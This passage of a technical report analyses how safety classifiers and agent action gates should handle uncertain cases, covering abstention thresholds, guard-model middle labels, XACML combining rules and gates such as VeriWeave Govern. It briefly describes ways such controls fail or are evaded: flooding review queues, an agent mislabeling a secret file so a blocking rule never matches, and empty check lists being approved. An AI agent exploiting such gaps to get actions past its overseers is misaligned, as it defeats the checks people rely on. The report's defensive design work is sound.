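Doctors use the same calculation. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derive two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test in between. In safety assessment, blocking corresponds to treating, and asking for context corresponds to testing.

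When one kind of error is worse than the other, this also changes which cases deserve a reviewer's time. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyze a system that decides the clear cases and sends the rest to people, who can review only a fixed number. If both errors are equally bad and the reviewer is perfect, a review reduces the expected loss by *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller, so reviewers should take the cases closest to 0.5. With *M* = 100 and *B* = 5, a correct answer reduces the expected loss by 4.76 for a case at 0.048 but by only 2.50 for a case at 0.5, so a moderation team should start with posts near 0.048 rather than 0.5.

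A full queue effectively raises *A*, the penalty for asking, because every new case displaces another. If *A* goes from 1 to 3, the range narrows to between 0.03 and 0.40, and the system should let through the items at 2 percent that it used to ask about. An attacker could cause this on purpose by flooding the queue with borderline posts.

### When the answer may be wrong

Real reviewers miss things. Suppose a reviewer catches a share *s* of harmful cases and approves all the harmless ones. Asking then costs *A* plus the harms that the reviewer misses:

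cost of asking = *A* + *p*(1 − *s*)*M*

Abstaining costs less than allowing above a lower limit of *A*/(*sM*), and less than blocking below an upper limit of (*B* − *A*)/(*B* + (1 − *s*)*M*).

| Share of harmful cases caught | Asking pays from | Asking pays up to |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.011 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.011 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.073 |
| 21% | 0.048 | 0.048 |

A reviewer who misses only one harmful case in twenty cuts the upper limit in half. For a post at *p* = 0.5, asking that reviewer costs 3.50 on average (1 for the question and 2.50 for the harm let through), while blocking the post costs 2.50. The lower limit barely moves because few cases near it are harmful, so the reviewer has little to miss. The two limits meet at *s* = 0.21, and asking a reviewer worse than that is never the best option.

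Some reviewers also block harmless cases. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, a paper on medical testing, gives thresholds that allow for both kinds of mistake. In this report's terms, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of harmful cases and wrongly blocks 10 percent of harmless ones is worth asking when the probability of harm is between 0.017 and 0.24. That range isn't much narrower than the one for a reviewer who only misses harmful cases, because wrongly blocking a harmless case does little damage in this example. Whether to ask therefore depends heavily on how much harm the reviewer misses, which someone has to measure.

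### The value of what is missing

All these limits assume that the answer exists. The probability alone can't tell the system whether it does.

Two posts both read "They should all be driven out of town", and each has a probability *p* of 0.05 of being harmful. One is a reply in a thread, and the system can look up the message before it. Nine times in ten, that message shows that "they" are a rival chess club, and *p* falls to 0. One time in ten, it shows that "they" are an ethnic minority, and *p* rises only to 0.5, since the writer may be quoting someone in order to object. The average is still 0.05. The other post is the only message from an account that its owner has since deleted, so the system has nothing to look up and nobody to ask.

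Without more information, the system should block both posts, at an expected cost of 4.75 each. For the reply, the lookup lets the system allow the post at no cost nine times in ten and block it at a cost of 2.50 once in ten, for an average of 0.25. This saves 4.50, or 3.50 net if the lookup costs 1. For the post from the deleted account, a search would cost 1 and save nothing. The system should therefore investigate the reply and block the other post without a search, even though both score 0.05.

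In general, if *q* is the probability of harm after the lookup, the lookup saves:

saving = min(*pM*, (1 − *p*)*B*) − average of min(*qM*, (1 − *q*)*B*)

The system should ask when the saving exceeds *A*. A perfect answer always moves *q* to 0 or 1, so the second term is zero and the range is again 0.01 to 0.80.

Information can also change the probability a good deal and still be useless. Suppose *p* is 0.30 and a lookup would move it to either 0.20 or 0.40. The system should block the item at all three values, so the lookup would not improve the decision. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes the same situation in Uganda, where doctors use a test called Xpert on patients with HIV who may have tuberculosis. If a patient's initial probability of tuberculosis is moderately high, a negative result brings it below the level at which treatment makes sense,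 and the doctor can withhold the drugs. If the initial probability is much higher, it stays above that level even after a negative result, so the doctor will treat the patient either way and has no reason to run the test.

This is a strong reason for a needs-context verdict to name what is missing. A system that receives only "unsure, 0.05" can't estimate the saving. Adding "previous message not supplied" lets it check whether the message exists and how hard it is to fetch, and past cases can show how often such a message settles the question. The missing information may also be something only a person knows. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forum post about an event that happened outside the platform. A moderator who heard about the event can judge the post, but one who didn't may do no better than the classifier.

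### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

Chow's rule assumes that the evaluator knows the true probabilities, so the only reason to abstain is that they are too close together to justify a verdict. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes this reason from another.

In ambiguity rejection, the model abstains because it can't reliably tell the classes apart for inputs like the one it was given. Harmful and harmless cases may look the same in the data the model receives, perhaps because a relevant feature is missing, or the model may be too simple for the real pattern. More training examples of the same kind won't fix either problem, but supplying the missing feature can fix the first. The post about driving "them" out of town is ambiguous in this sense.

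In novelty rejection, the model abstains because the case is unlike anything in its training data. The survey lists several causes, including inputs built to fool the classifier, broken sensors and gradual changes in the data. In moderation, an example would be a threat written in slang coined last month.

Most classifiers can flag only ambiguity. They learn the boundary between the classes but not which inputs are common, so they can give an input a confident score without any basis for it. If the new slang resembles ordinary chat, the score may be 0.003, and a rule that requests context only for scores between 0.01 and 0.80 will let the threat through. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a model of the training data itself, which can run as a separate filter in front of the classifier. That model must also give unfamiliar inputs a higher outlier score than any training example, or no threshold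 will separate them.

The previous message may make clear what an ambiguous post means. If a post is in unfamiliar slang and the previous message is too, the classifier can't read either one, so the case should go to someone who knows the slang.

### Coverage and selective risk

An evaluator that may abstain has two parts, one that gives an answer and one that decides whether to release it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write these as *f* and *g*, where *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system releases the answer for case *x* and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is then the average of *g*(*x*), which gives:

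selective risk = average of [loss on *x* × *g*(*x*)] ÷ coverage

Raising the confidence required for an answer usually lowers both risk and coverage. Plotting one against the other at every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, which allows a fair comparison of evaluators that abstain at different rates. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, summarizes the curve by the area under it and reports the risk at 80 and 90 percent coverage.

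Geifman and El-Yaniv let a network abstain when its confidence was low on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network got about 6.5 percent of the images wrong when it had to label all of them. They chose a confidence threshold on half of the held-out images and tested it on the other half. With a target error rate of 1 percent, the network labeled 79 percent of the test images and got 0.92 percent of those wrong. With a target of 5 percent, it labeled 96 percent. Abstaining on a few percent of the images removed about a quarter of the errors, but further improvements required abstaining on many more.

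The loss in these experiments counts every error as 1, which can badly mislead a safety team. The earlier evaluator abstained on 200 of 1,000 posts and got 40 of the rest wrong. With the costs used above, its total, including 200 for the questions it asked, is 400 if all 40 errors are wrong blocks and 4,200 if they are all missed harms. Coverage and selective risk are the same in both cases. The definition permits a loss that weights missed harms more heavily, and safety evaluations should either use one or report the two kinds of error separately.

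### Guessed costs, bad probabilities and rare disasters

Nobody knows that a missed harm is exactly twenty times as bad as a wrong block. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this objection to cost-based rules, using the example of setting the costs for a car's autopilot to hand over to the driver. Medicine has used such thresholds for decades, but according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, there is no consensus on the best way to determine a treatment threshold, and it varies with how individual doctors and patients weigh the risks.

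But a system that can't ask also depends on guessed costs, sometimes more heavily. Suppose an item has *p* = 0.05 and the true value of *M* could be anywhere from 50 to 200. A system that can only allow or block should allow the item if *M* is 50 and block it if *M* is 200. A system that can ask and get a reliable answer should ask in either case. For that system, bad guesses about *M* matter mostly near the lower limit, which falls from 0.02 to 0.005 as *M* rises from 50 to 200.

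Operators can set a target instead of costs. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways: fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimize selective risk. Choosing a target still involves a value judgment, because it implies costs even if nobody has stated them. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, cite a proof that the cost-based and target-based versions are equivalent. For example, a team that sends every case with a probability of harm between 0.03 and 0.40 to a perfect reviewer is acting as if a missed harm were twenty times as bad as a wrong block. Working out that ratio may make it easier to debate.

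Inaccurate probability estimates are a more serious problem. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Some errors are harmless, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. If the system blocks above 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

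A ranking of cases can also be enough to set the threshold for abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method sorts cases by the network's scores, without treating the scores as probabilities. It then checks the error rate on labeled examples and picks a threshold that meets the target risk with a stated confidence (99.9 percent in their experiments). If the scores rank cases badly, the guarantee still holds, but the system has to abstain more often.

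The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. Attackers deliberately try to break this assumption, and a new kind of harm can also break it. The low thresholds that safety work requires are also hard to check. If reviewers examine 300 items that the evaluator scored as safe and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful items could still be about 1 percent, the point in the example where asking becomes better than deciding.

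Rare, severe harms make this worse. Suppose *M* is 10,000 and the other costs stay the same. An evaluator with a selective risk of 0.01 percent looks excellent, but if its one error in 10,000 decisions is a missed harm, that error costs as much as 2,000 wrong blocks. With a perfect reviewer, asking is the best choice when the probability of harm is between 0.0001 and 0.80, so the system should ask about almost everything that isn't plainly harmful. With a reviewer who catches 90 percent of harms, the upper limit falls to 0.004, and above that the system should block without asking. The system can rely less on a fallible reviewer's approval as the potential harm becomes more severe.

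Averages are a poor guide here, and one remedy is to limit missed harms separately. Ndaoud and colleagues analyze a version of this approach that fixes the rate of one kind of error, controls the other and abstains as rarely as those limits allow. Setting the limit still requires data, and confirming a rate below 0.0001 would require reviewing about 30,000 items and finding no harm in any of them. For the most severe harms, basing the rule on the action itself is more practical. For example, a gate on bank transfers can require a confirmed payee every time, so nobody has to estimate whether one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent.

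## Uncertain labels in content classifiers

A system that approves bank transfers can require a confirmed payee, but a content classifier often has only a short text and a policy. A friend might send "I'm going to kill you tonight" before a video game, and a violent former partner might send the same words. Several classifiers have a third label, or a third action, for cases that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. Most of these don't distinguish between low confidence, contested policy and missing context, although more information would resolve only the last.

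### Three reasons for doubt

A classifier has low confidence when it can't settle on a label even though a competent reader of the same text could. A model trained on English may give a harmless post in mixed Tamil and English a score of 0.5, while anyone who speaks both languages would clear it at once. The post needs a better reader. (Whether a classifier's stated confidence is accurate is a further problem.)

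A policy is contested when competent readers have all the relevant facts and still disagree, because the rule is vague or their values differ. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide what it requires, and the decision then covers every similar case.

It is hard to tell these apart from the labels alone. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) measures how much language models disagree when they label two safety datasets, using binary entropy:

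entropy = −P(safe) log₂ P(safe) − P(unsafe) log₂ P(unsafe)

The entropy of the labels is 0 when all the labelers agree and 1 when they split evenly, whatever the reason for the split. Some disagreements came from mistakes, where labelers disagreed about a safe reply to an unsafe prompt although the task was to judge only the reply. Others came from gaps in the policy, such as how to treat a reply that refuses to answer but explains how to search for the answer. Still others came from labelers' different views of sexual content.

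A better test is to give the same text to several careful reviewers. If they agree, the classifier had low confidence. If they disagree, they can read the thread and review the text again. If they now agree, context was missing, and if they don't, the policy is probably contested. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) draws a similar line between ambiguity, which context can reduce, and disagreement. It adds that people often can't know in advance which context to get. Wikipedia's moderators, for example, may look at a user's past behavior, IP address or related activity.

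Seeing the thread doesn't change the toxicity label of most comments. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), one group of annotators labeled 250 comments with context and another labeled them without it. Context changed the majority label for only 13 comments, making 9 toxic and 4 non-toxic. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) used a random sample of 10,000 posts and also found that showing the previous post usually left the score unchanged. When the score did change, it usually fell. An evaluator that asked for the thread every time would therefore gain nothing from most of its requests. It also can't safely guess how the thread would change a label, because context more often raised toxicity in the first study and lowered it in the second. Ambiguous threats are probably more sensitive to context than a random post.

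### Labels that mix them

NVIDIA's "Needs Caution" label comes closest to a needs-context verdict, at least in its definition. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 26,000 exchanges between people and language models. Twelve annotators sorted the exchanges into "Safe", "Needs Caution" and a set of unsafe categories, and each exchange received at least three annotations. "Needs Caution" applies only to "ambiguous cases where there is not enough context to determine safety". The aim was to avoid calling such cases unsafe and blocking the user.

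The instructions to annotators are broader. Annotators are supposed to use the label when they aren't sure whether a text is toxic (for example, "Off-course you want to hurt me!"), when the context is insufficient, or when neither "safe" nor "other" fits. The wording used to train the guard models is broader still, because it includes text that is "unethical or immoral in general". A clear but nasty remark could therefore get the same label as an ambiguous threat.

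Aegis's "Needs Caution" category accounts for 3,461 labels, about 13 percent of the total and more than any single unsafe category. That count doesn't show how many of the texts lacked context. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) audited the category definitions in 17 safety taxonomies and coded "Needs Caution" as the only underspecified category of Aegis's 14.

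Alibaba's Qwen team combined two kinds of doubt in the definition itself. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models with the labels "Safe", "Controversial" and "Unsafe". "Controversial" means content "whose harmfulness may be context-dependent or subject to disagreement across different applications". That covers both missing context and contested policy, but the team produced the training labels in a way that mainly picks up low confidence:

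1. It started with more than 1.19 million prompts and responses. For the unlabeled ones, several Qwen models voted on the label. Few examples came out as controversial.
2. It split the data in half and trained two models on each half, varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one model was strict and the other lenient.
3. It ran each pair of models on the half they hadn't trained on, and labeled an example "Controversial" if the two models disagreed.
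4. It used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct errors in the resulting labels.

(The report contradicts itself on how to make a model strict. It first finds that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, then describes the strict model as the one with extra safe examples. The method works the same way with the names swapped.)

This process labels an example "Controversial" when it is close enough to the boundary for a change in the training mix to move it across. The process doesn't check whether a missing fact would settle the case. If both models confidently treat the death threat as unsafe, it gets the label "Unsafe", no matter how much the correct label depends on the thread.

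Researchers who use language models as labelers can run into the same problem. The prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) offers four answers: very toxic, toxic, hard to say and not toxic. The model answers with a single letter, so it gives no reason for choosing "hard to say". Another version of the prompt in the study includes the parent comment. If the model no longer chooses "hard to say" when the parent comment is added, missing context was probably the reason.

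### Mapping the label to safe or unsafe

Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, on their labels. The Defensive version treats "Needs Caution" as unsafe, and the Permissive version treats it as safe. Qwen3Guard returns all three labels, and the operator can count "Controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Both teams tested their models on the same three sets of prompts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the model flags.

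| Test set | Aegis, label counts as unsafe | Aegis, label counts as safe | Qwen3Guard-8B, label counts as unsafe | Qwen3Guard-8B, label counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 85 | 76 | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68 | 77 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 64 | 68 | 68.9 | 82.8 |

Counting the label as unsafe gives better scores on the Aegis test set and worse scores on the other two. The Qwen team attributes this to Aegis having a stricter policy than the others.

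Part of the gap on Aegis comes from the grading. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) reports that evaluations of these models always count the ambiguous examples as unsafe. The test set has 639 unsafe examples and 148 ambiguous ones. A Permissive model that made no errors by its own training labels would still miss all 148 and score 90. The two versions also have the same area under the precision-recall curve, 0.941, which suggests the mapping mostly moved the cut-off and didn't change how well the model ranks cases.

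The choice of mapping also affects comparisons between products. Qwen3Guard-8B's reported average of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better mode for each benchmark. With a single mode throughout, the average is 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing model, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. *UniGuard* (2026) compares its guard model with Qwen3Guard and others by mapping every label to safe or unsafe. In the Qwen team's tests of its 4-billion-parameter model, the choice of mapping alone changes the Aegis score by 14.5 points.

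Still, the middle label helps with contested policy. When the Qwen team trained the 4-billion-parameter model without it, the model scored 71.1 on ToxicChat. With the label, and with "Controversial" counted as safe, it scored 80.9. An operator who knows how strict its policy is can likewise choose whether to count "Controversial" as safe or unsafe, without retraining the model.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a competing platform, objects that Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label is a "lumped uncertainty region" that operators must accept or reject as a whole. The platform instead lets operators set a sensitivity threshold and a list of banned categories for each request. The objection is slightly overstated, since Qwen3Guard also returns a harm category, and a developer could block controversial content about self-harm while allowing controversial content about copyright. But no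 such setting can separate the friend's message from the former partner's, because the two messages have the same words and therefore get the same category and score.

### Two-value outputs and a path to review

Other systems return only two labels and handle uncertainty separately. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a guard model that applies the written policy a developer puts in its prompt. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which OpenAI prepared with ROOST, a maker of open-source moderation tools, gives a template in which the model answers 0 for safe or 1 for a violation. The guide recommends adding an escalation path for manual review of ambiguous cases. Developers can also ask the model for a confidence level and a short rationale.

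The guide's sample spam policy calls for lowering the severity of an unclear case by one level and seeking clarification, but the output format has no value for "seek clarification". The severity levels are 0, 2, 3 and 4, so an unclear case at level 2 would drop to level 1, which doesn't exist. The only output marked "escalate" is for malicious spam, such as phishing, which is escalated because of its severity rather than because of doubt.

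Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, try to remove uncertainty by clarifying the policy before the classifier runs. CoPE is a small model that returns 0 or 1 for content under any written policy. For each policy in the training data, the team wrote a draft, had a language model reword it without changing its meaning, and labeled the same posts under both versions. They examined the posts whose labels differed, clarified the policy, and repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

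This is good evidence that rewriting a policy can remove a lot of disagreement without any new facts about the posts. But the team deliberately left out criteria that require outside information or a judgment about the author's intentions. That is sensible for training a classifier, although it excludes most of what makes the death threat hard to judge.

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) reworded the posts instead of the policy. They trained a hate-speech detector on English that allows posts scoring below 0.031, flags those above 0.80 and sends the rest to review. They used 738 English examples to choose the thresholds that sent the fewest posts to review while allowing at most 5 percent of hateful posts and flagging at most 10 percent of harmless ones.

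They then tested 3,017 posts, each in English and in an automatically generated mix of Tamil and English. The detector chose different actions for the two versions in 26.5 percent of cases. For example, it sent "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim" to review in English but flagged the mixed version. To reduce such errors, the team tried sending a post to review whenever its two versions got different actions. They compared this with a simpler rule that sends a post to review if the detector's confidence is below 0.965.

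| Posts and rule | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | All posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, two thresholds | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Mixed, two thresholds | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Mixed, low confidence goes to review | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Mixed, disagreement goes to review | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

The disagreement rule more than halved both kinds of error on mixed posts, but it sent more posts to review. Sending a post to review never counts as an error in this study, so a useless detector can look perfect. HateBERT, another model tested, made no errors of either kind because it sent every post to review.

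The study has other limits. It covers one language pair, and the team discarded about a quarter of the generated posts, so the rest may be cleaner than real posts. The rule also needs a second version of each post. The experiment had the English original, but a real platform would have to translate the post, and the study didn't measure the cost or errors of translation. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also warn that the extra reviews may fall mostly on communities that mix languages.

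Rewording a post can reveal that a classifier has low confidence in its label, and rewording the policy can reveal unclear rules. Neither test is likely to reveal that the post's thread is missing, because the classifier doesn't see the thread before or after the rewording and may give the same wrong answer both times.

### One message through each scheme

If we apply each scheme's written rules to "I'm going to kill you tonight", with no thread attached, we get the following (a trained model might behave differently):

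- **Aegis.** The message fits the definition of a threat, which is a communication of intent to harm another person. An annotator who notices the missing context could equally choose "Needs Caution". The Defensive model would then treat it as unsafe and the Permissive model as safe.
- **Qwen3Guard.** By definition the message should be "Controversial", because its harmfulness depends on context. Strict mode blocks it and loose mode allows it.
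- **gpt-oss-safeguard.** The answer is 1 if the policy bans any statement of intent to kill. If the policy bans only sincere threats, the model has to guess unless the developer has added a third output.
- **CoPE.** A policy in the style of its training data would have to ignore the sender's intentions, so the answer depends on the words alone and is the same for both senders.
- **The code-mixed pipeline.** Suppose a threat detector replaces the hate-speech detector. The message goes to review if its score falls between the thresholds or if its two versions get different actions. If both versions score above 0.80, the system flags it automatically.

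Even when one of these schemes sends the message to a person, the label doesn't specify what that person should look for. A needs-context verdict should do so:

> This message **needs context**. The sender says they will kill the recipient tonight, which breaks the policy if it is a threat, but not if it is a joke or talk about a game. The missing context is the earlier messages in this thread and the relationship between sender and recipient, including any past threats, reports or blocks. A thread about a game between regular opponents would support "safe", while a recent breakup or an earlier threat would support "unsafe". This context is needed immediately because the message refers to tonight.

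The platform can probably retrieve the thread and any blocks within seconds. It may have no record of a breakup, so a person might have to ask the recipient. The sender's word is much weaker evidence, since someone who meant the threat would have a strong reason to call it a joke.

The verdict also doesn't determine what to do with the message. Blocking the death threat could hide a real warning from the person in danger. Egal and Taskin raise a similar problem with children who tell a chatbot about abuse. Every classifier they audited produces a flag meant to block, filter or refuse, but suppressing the child's message would make things worse. Urgent review is better for the death threat, if a reviewer is available in time.

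### Does a middle label only postpone the decision?

The middle labels in Aegis and Qwen3Guard can fairly be criticized for only postponing the decision when software converts them straight to safe or unsafe, because nobody gathers more information before acting. The label then works as an adjustable threshold. That is enough when a policy is contested, because the operator is the right person to choose, but it doesn't help when the conversation thread is missing.

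A verdict that specifies the missing thread lets the system decide with better evidence. Suppose 1,000 posts each have a 5 percent chance of being harmful, with the same losses as before: 100 for a missed harm, 5 for a wrong block and 1 for a lookup. Treating them all as safe gives an expected loss of 5,000, and treating them all as unsafe gives 4,750. Suppose the system can also see that 600 of the posts have a previous message, and that these messages are as informative as the one about the chess club. Looking them up before deciding gives an expected loss of 1.25 per post, or 750 in total. Blocking the other 400 adds 1,900, for a total of 2,650.

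The objection still holds for those 400 posts. Their context doesn't exist or nobody can get it, so the operator needs a default, and should choose it before the first such post arrives.

The savings also depend on using the label only when context is missing. Otherwise the system will look up context for threads where it can't change the answer. With a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer could define a third output that must name the missing item, and have the software reject it if that field is empty or names something the model already has. Cases where the model is unsure for other reasons could go to a stronger evaluator, and disputes about the rule could go to whoever writes the policy.

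## Unresolved verdicts in access control and agent gates

A content classifier usually gives one verdict on one text. A gate, software that decides whether an AI agent's proposed action may run, often has to combine several checks. It may check whether the agent is allowed to use the tool, whether the recipient is approved and whether an attachment contains personal data. If one check returns no answer, the gate needs a rule for combining the missing result with the others. Designers of access control systems, which govern who can open which files, worked on this problem long before AI agents existed.

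### The four results in XACML

XACML is a language for writing access rules. The standards body OASIS publishes it, and OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* dates version 3.0 to January 2013. One component, the decision point, compares a request with the policies. Another, the enforcement point, acts on the result, which is one of four:

- **Permit:** the policies allow the request.
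- **Deny:** the policies forbid it.
- **NotApplicable:** no policy matches the request.
- **Indeterminate:** the decision point couldn't decide, for example because a policy has a syntax error or a fact about the user is missing.

A newer draft from OASIS keeps the same four.

An Indeterminate result can work like a needs-context verdict. If the decision point lacks a fact, it can attach a "missing-attribute" status and list the facts it needs. Each entry has a field for who must vouch for the fact. The enforcement point can then add the facts and resubmit the request. To prevent an endless exchange, OASIS forbids the decision point from listing any fact that the original request already supplied. The decision point must eventually permit, deny or give another reason it can't decide.

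This only works if the policy's author marked the fact as required. OASIS gives the example of a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If the credit database is down, or the person has used a privacy setting to hide the record, the decision point may find no sign of a credit risk and grant access.

NotApplicable is also easy to misuse. OASIS notes that many web servers treat it as permission, which is dangerous because the same address can be written in several ways. Suppose a rule forbids access to `/payroll/` and someone requests `/public/../payroll/`, which leads to the same folder. If the software compares only the text, the rule doesn't match, the result is NotApplicable and the server grants access. OASIS recommends adding a policy that denies whatever no other policy covers. In its security notes, it also says that enforcement points should refuse access without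 an explicit Permit, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

### Two passes, a timeout and a check that did not apply

Suppose an agent wants to email a spreadsheet to an outside contractor, and the gate runs four checks:

- The agent has permission to send email: pass.
- The contractor is on the approved list: pass.
- The scan for personal data: timed out.
- The spending limit: not applicable, because sending an email costs nothing.

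In XACML, a combining algorithm turns separate results into one. The United Nations telecommunications agency lists several of these algorithms in its edition of the standard (ITU, 2013), and they give very different results here. The table treats each check as a small policy that returns Permit when it passes and Deny when it finds a problem.

| Algorithm | How it combines results | The email |
|---|---|---|
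| Permit-unless-deny | Permits unless something denies | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Denies unless something permits | Permit |
| Permit-overrides | Any Permit wins | Permit |
| Deny-overrides | Any Deny wins, and a failed check that might have denied leaves the result open | Indeterminate |
| First-applicable | Skips NotApplicable and takes the next result it reaches | Depends on the order |
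| Only-one-applicable | Expects exactly one policy to apply | Indeterminate, because more than one applies |

Permit-unless-deny allows the email because no check denied it, so a spreadsheet that nobody has scanned goes out. Deny-unless-permit sounds stricter but also allows the email, because it needs only one Permit and the approved-recipient check returns one. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, who wrote a formal version of the standard, warn that its English prose leads to misinterpretation, and the algorithms' names can also mislead readers.

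Deny-overrides is the safest of the six for this email. It is also more precise than blocking a decision whenever a check fails, because XACML internally tracks what the failed check could have returned. Indeterminate{D} means the check could only have denied, Indeterminate{P} that it could only have permitted, and Indeterminate{DP} that it could have done either. The scan could have permitted or denied the email, so the email stays unresolved. If the timeout had instead occurred in a rule that lets managers approve emails to unlisted recipients, deny-overrides would have permitted the email, since that rule could only have added another Permit.

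The logician Stephen Kleene's three-valued "and" gives a simpler way to require every applicable check to pass. Each check is true, false or unknown, and "unknown" means that the answer is true or false but nobody has it yet. The combined value is known only if it would be the same either way:

| and | Pass | Unknown | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | Pass | Unknown | Fail |
| **Unknown** | Unknown | Unknown | Fail |
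| **Fail** | Fail | Fail | Fail |

If a failed check counts as 0, an unknown one as ½ and a passed one as 1, the gate's result is the lowest value among the checks. The email gets min(1, 1, ½) = ½, so it is unresolved. If the contractor had not been on the approved list, the result would be min(1, 0, ½) = 0, and the gate could refuse the email without waiting for the scan.

The spending limit has no value in this calculation, so the gate leaves it out. If the gate counted it as unknown, it would hold every email forever, because no retry could produce an answer. But there must be a good reason to believe that a check doesn't apply before the gate leaves it out. In the payroll example, the rule did apply and the software failed to detect this.

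Leaving out checks also creates a problem when none remain. In logic, "every applicable check passed" is true if there are no applicable checks. Programming languages follow the same convention, so Python's `all([])` returns `True`. If a gate collects results in a list and approves the action when `all` returns `True`, it will approve even if every check crashes before adding a result. A gate therefore needs a separate rule for an empty list.

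Requiring every check to pass also leaves more actions unresolved as the number of checks grows, just as an agent that makes more tool calls is more likely to run into a failed check. When actions can do serious damage, holding them is still much better than approving them on partial evidence, but somebody has to handle the held actions.

### Gates that send missing evidence to review

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a gate that sits between a company's AI agents and the tools they use. It contains no language model in its final decision, and it works as follows:

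1. The agent submits the proposed action in fixed fields, including the operation, the resource, the purpose and any supporting evidence, such as an approved change ticket.
2. The gate finds every rule that matches. Each rule calls for allow, review or deny, and lists the types of evidence it requires.
3. The gate checks the evidence for its source, date and signature, and for contradictions. Ten weak documents can't replace one required change ticket.
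4. If any matching rule calls for deny, the gate denies the action. Otherwise it sends the action to a person if a rule calls for review, if required evidence is missing or rejected, or if no rule matches. It allows the action only if none of these is true.

If the gate requires a scan report for the email to the contractor, the timeout sends the email to a reviewer. The spending rule doesn't match, so it has no effect. An action that no rule covers also goes to a reviewer, whereas OASIS recommends denying it. Review is more useful for agents because they often attempt things the rule writers didn't anticipate, but it requires enough reviewers.

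The design guarantees that an agent can't turn a review into an allow by withholding evidence, but the guarantee doesn't cover the facts that determine which rules match. If an agent labels a secret file "internal", a rule against sending secret files out of the company won't match. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues want those facts to come from sources with their own authentication, so a company would have to secure its file labels before relying on the gate.

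On 60,000 synthetic cases, the gate agreed with the correct labels 98.9 percent of the time and wrongly allowed none. The program that generated the labels follows the same rules about evidence and review as the gate, so the test mostly shows that the software does what its designers intended.

With its evidence requirement switched off, the gate wrongly allowed 28.7 percent of all cases. It wrongly allowed 21.2 percent without the rule that a deny always wins, and 12.8 percent without the rule that sends unfamiliar actions to review. The percentages depend on the mix of synthetic cases, but each part catches a substantial number of errors that the others miss.

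A separate test used 150 invented scenarios based on European Union and Austrian rules. Two people labeled them independently and agreed on every one: 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. VeriWeave Govern wrongly allowed none, but 30 of its 50 reviews were unnecessary because those cases should have been allowed. Two general-purpose policy engines, OPA and Cedar, scored the same.

Gemma 4 31B, a language model given the facts of each case, agreed with the two people on 146 of the 150 cases and also wrongly allowed none. The test contained only 70 cases that a system should not have allowed, so the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as about 4 percent. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues still prefer a gate with fixed rules because someone can replay its decisions and get the same result. They see the unnecessary reviews as a reason to write more specific policies.

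### Gates that abstain when a check cannot finish

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule very close to Kleene's to check what AI agents report about company finances. A language model extracts the figures, periods and units behind a claim and quotes the source of each figure. Ordinary software then discards any quote that doesn't appear in the source.

FinVerify uses fixed rules to decide which of five groups of checks apply to a claim: dates, sources, whether the figures are comparable, arithmetic, and whether the agent used the right formula. It rejects the claim if any required check proves a violation, accepts it if every required check passes, and otherwise abstains. For example, if the user asks for an answer based on what was public in March and FinVerify can't find a filing's publication date, it abstains even if the arithmetic is correct. It also abstains if no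 check applies, so a claim can't be accepted just because there was nothing to check.

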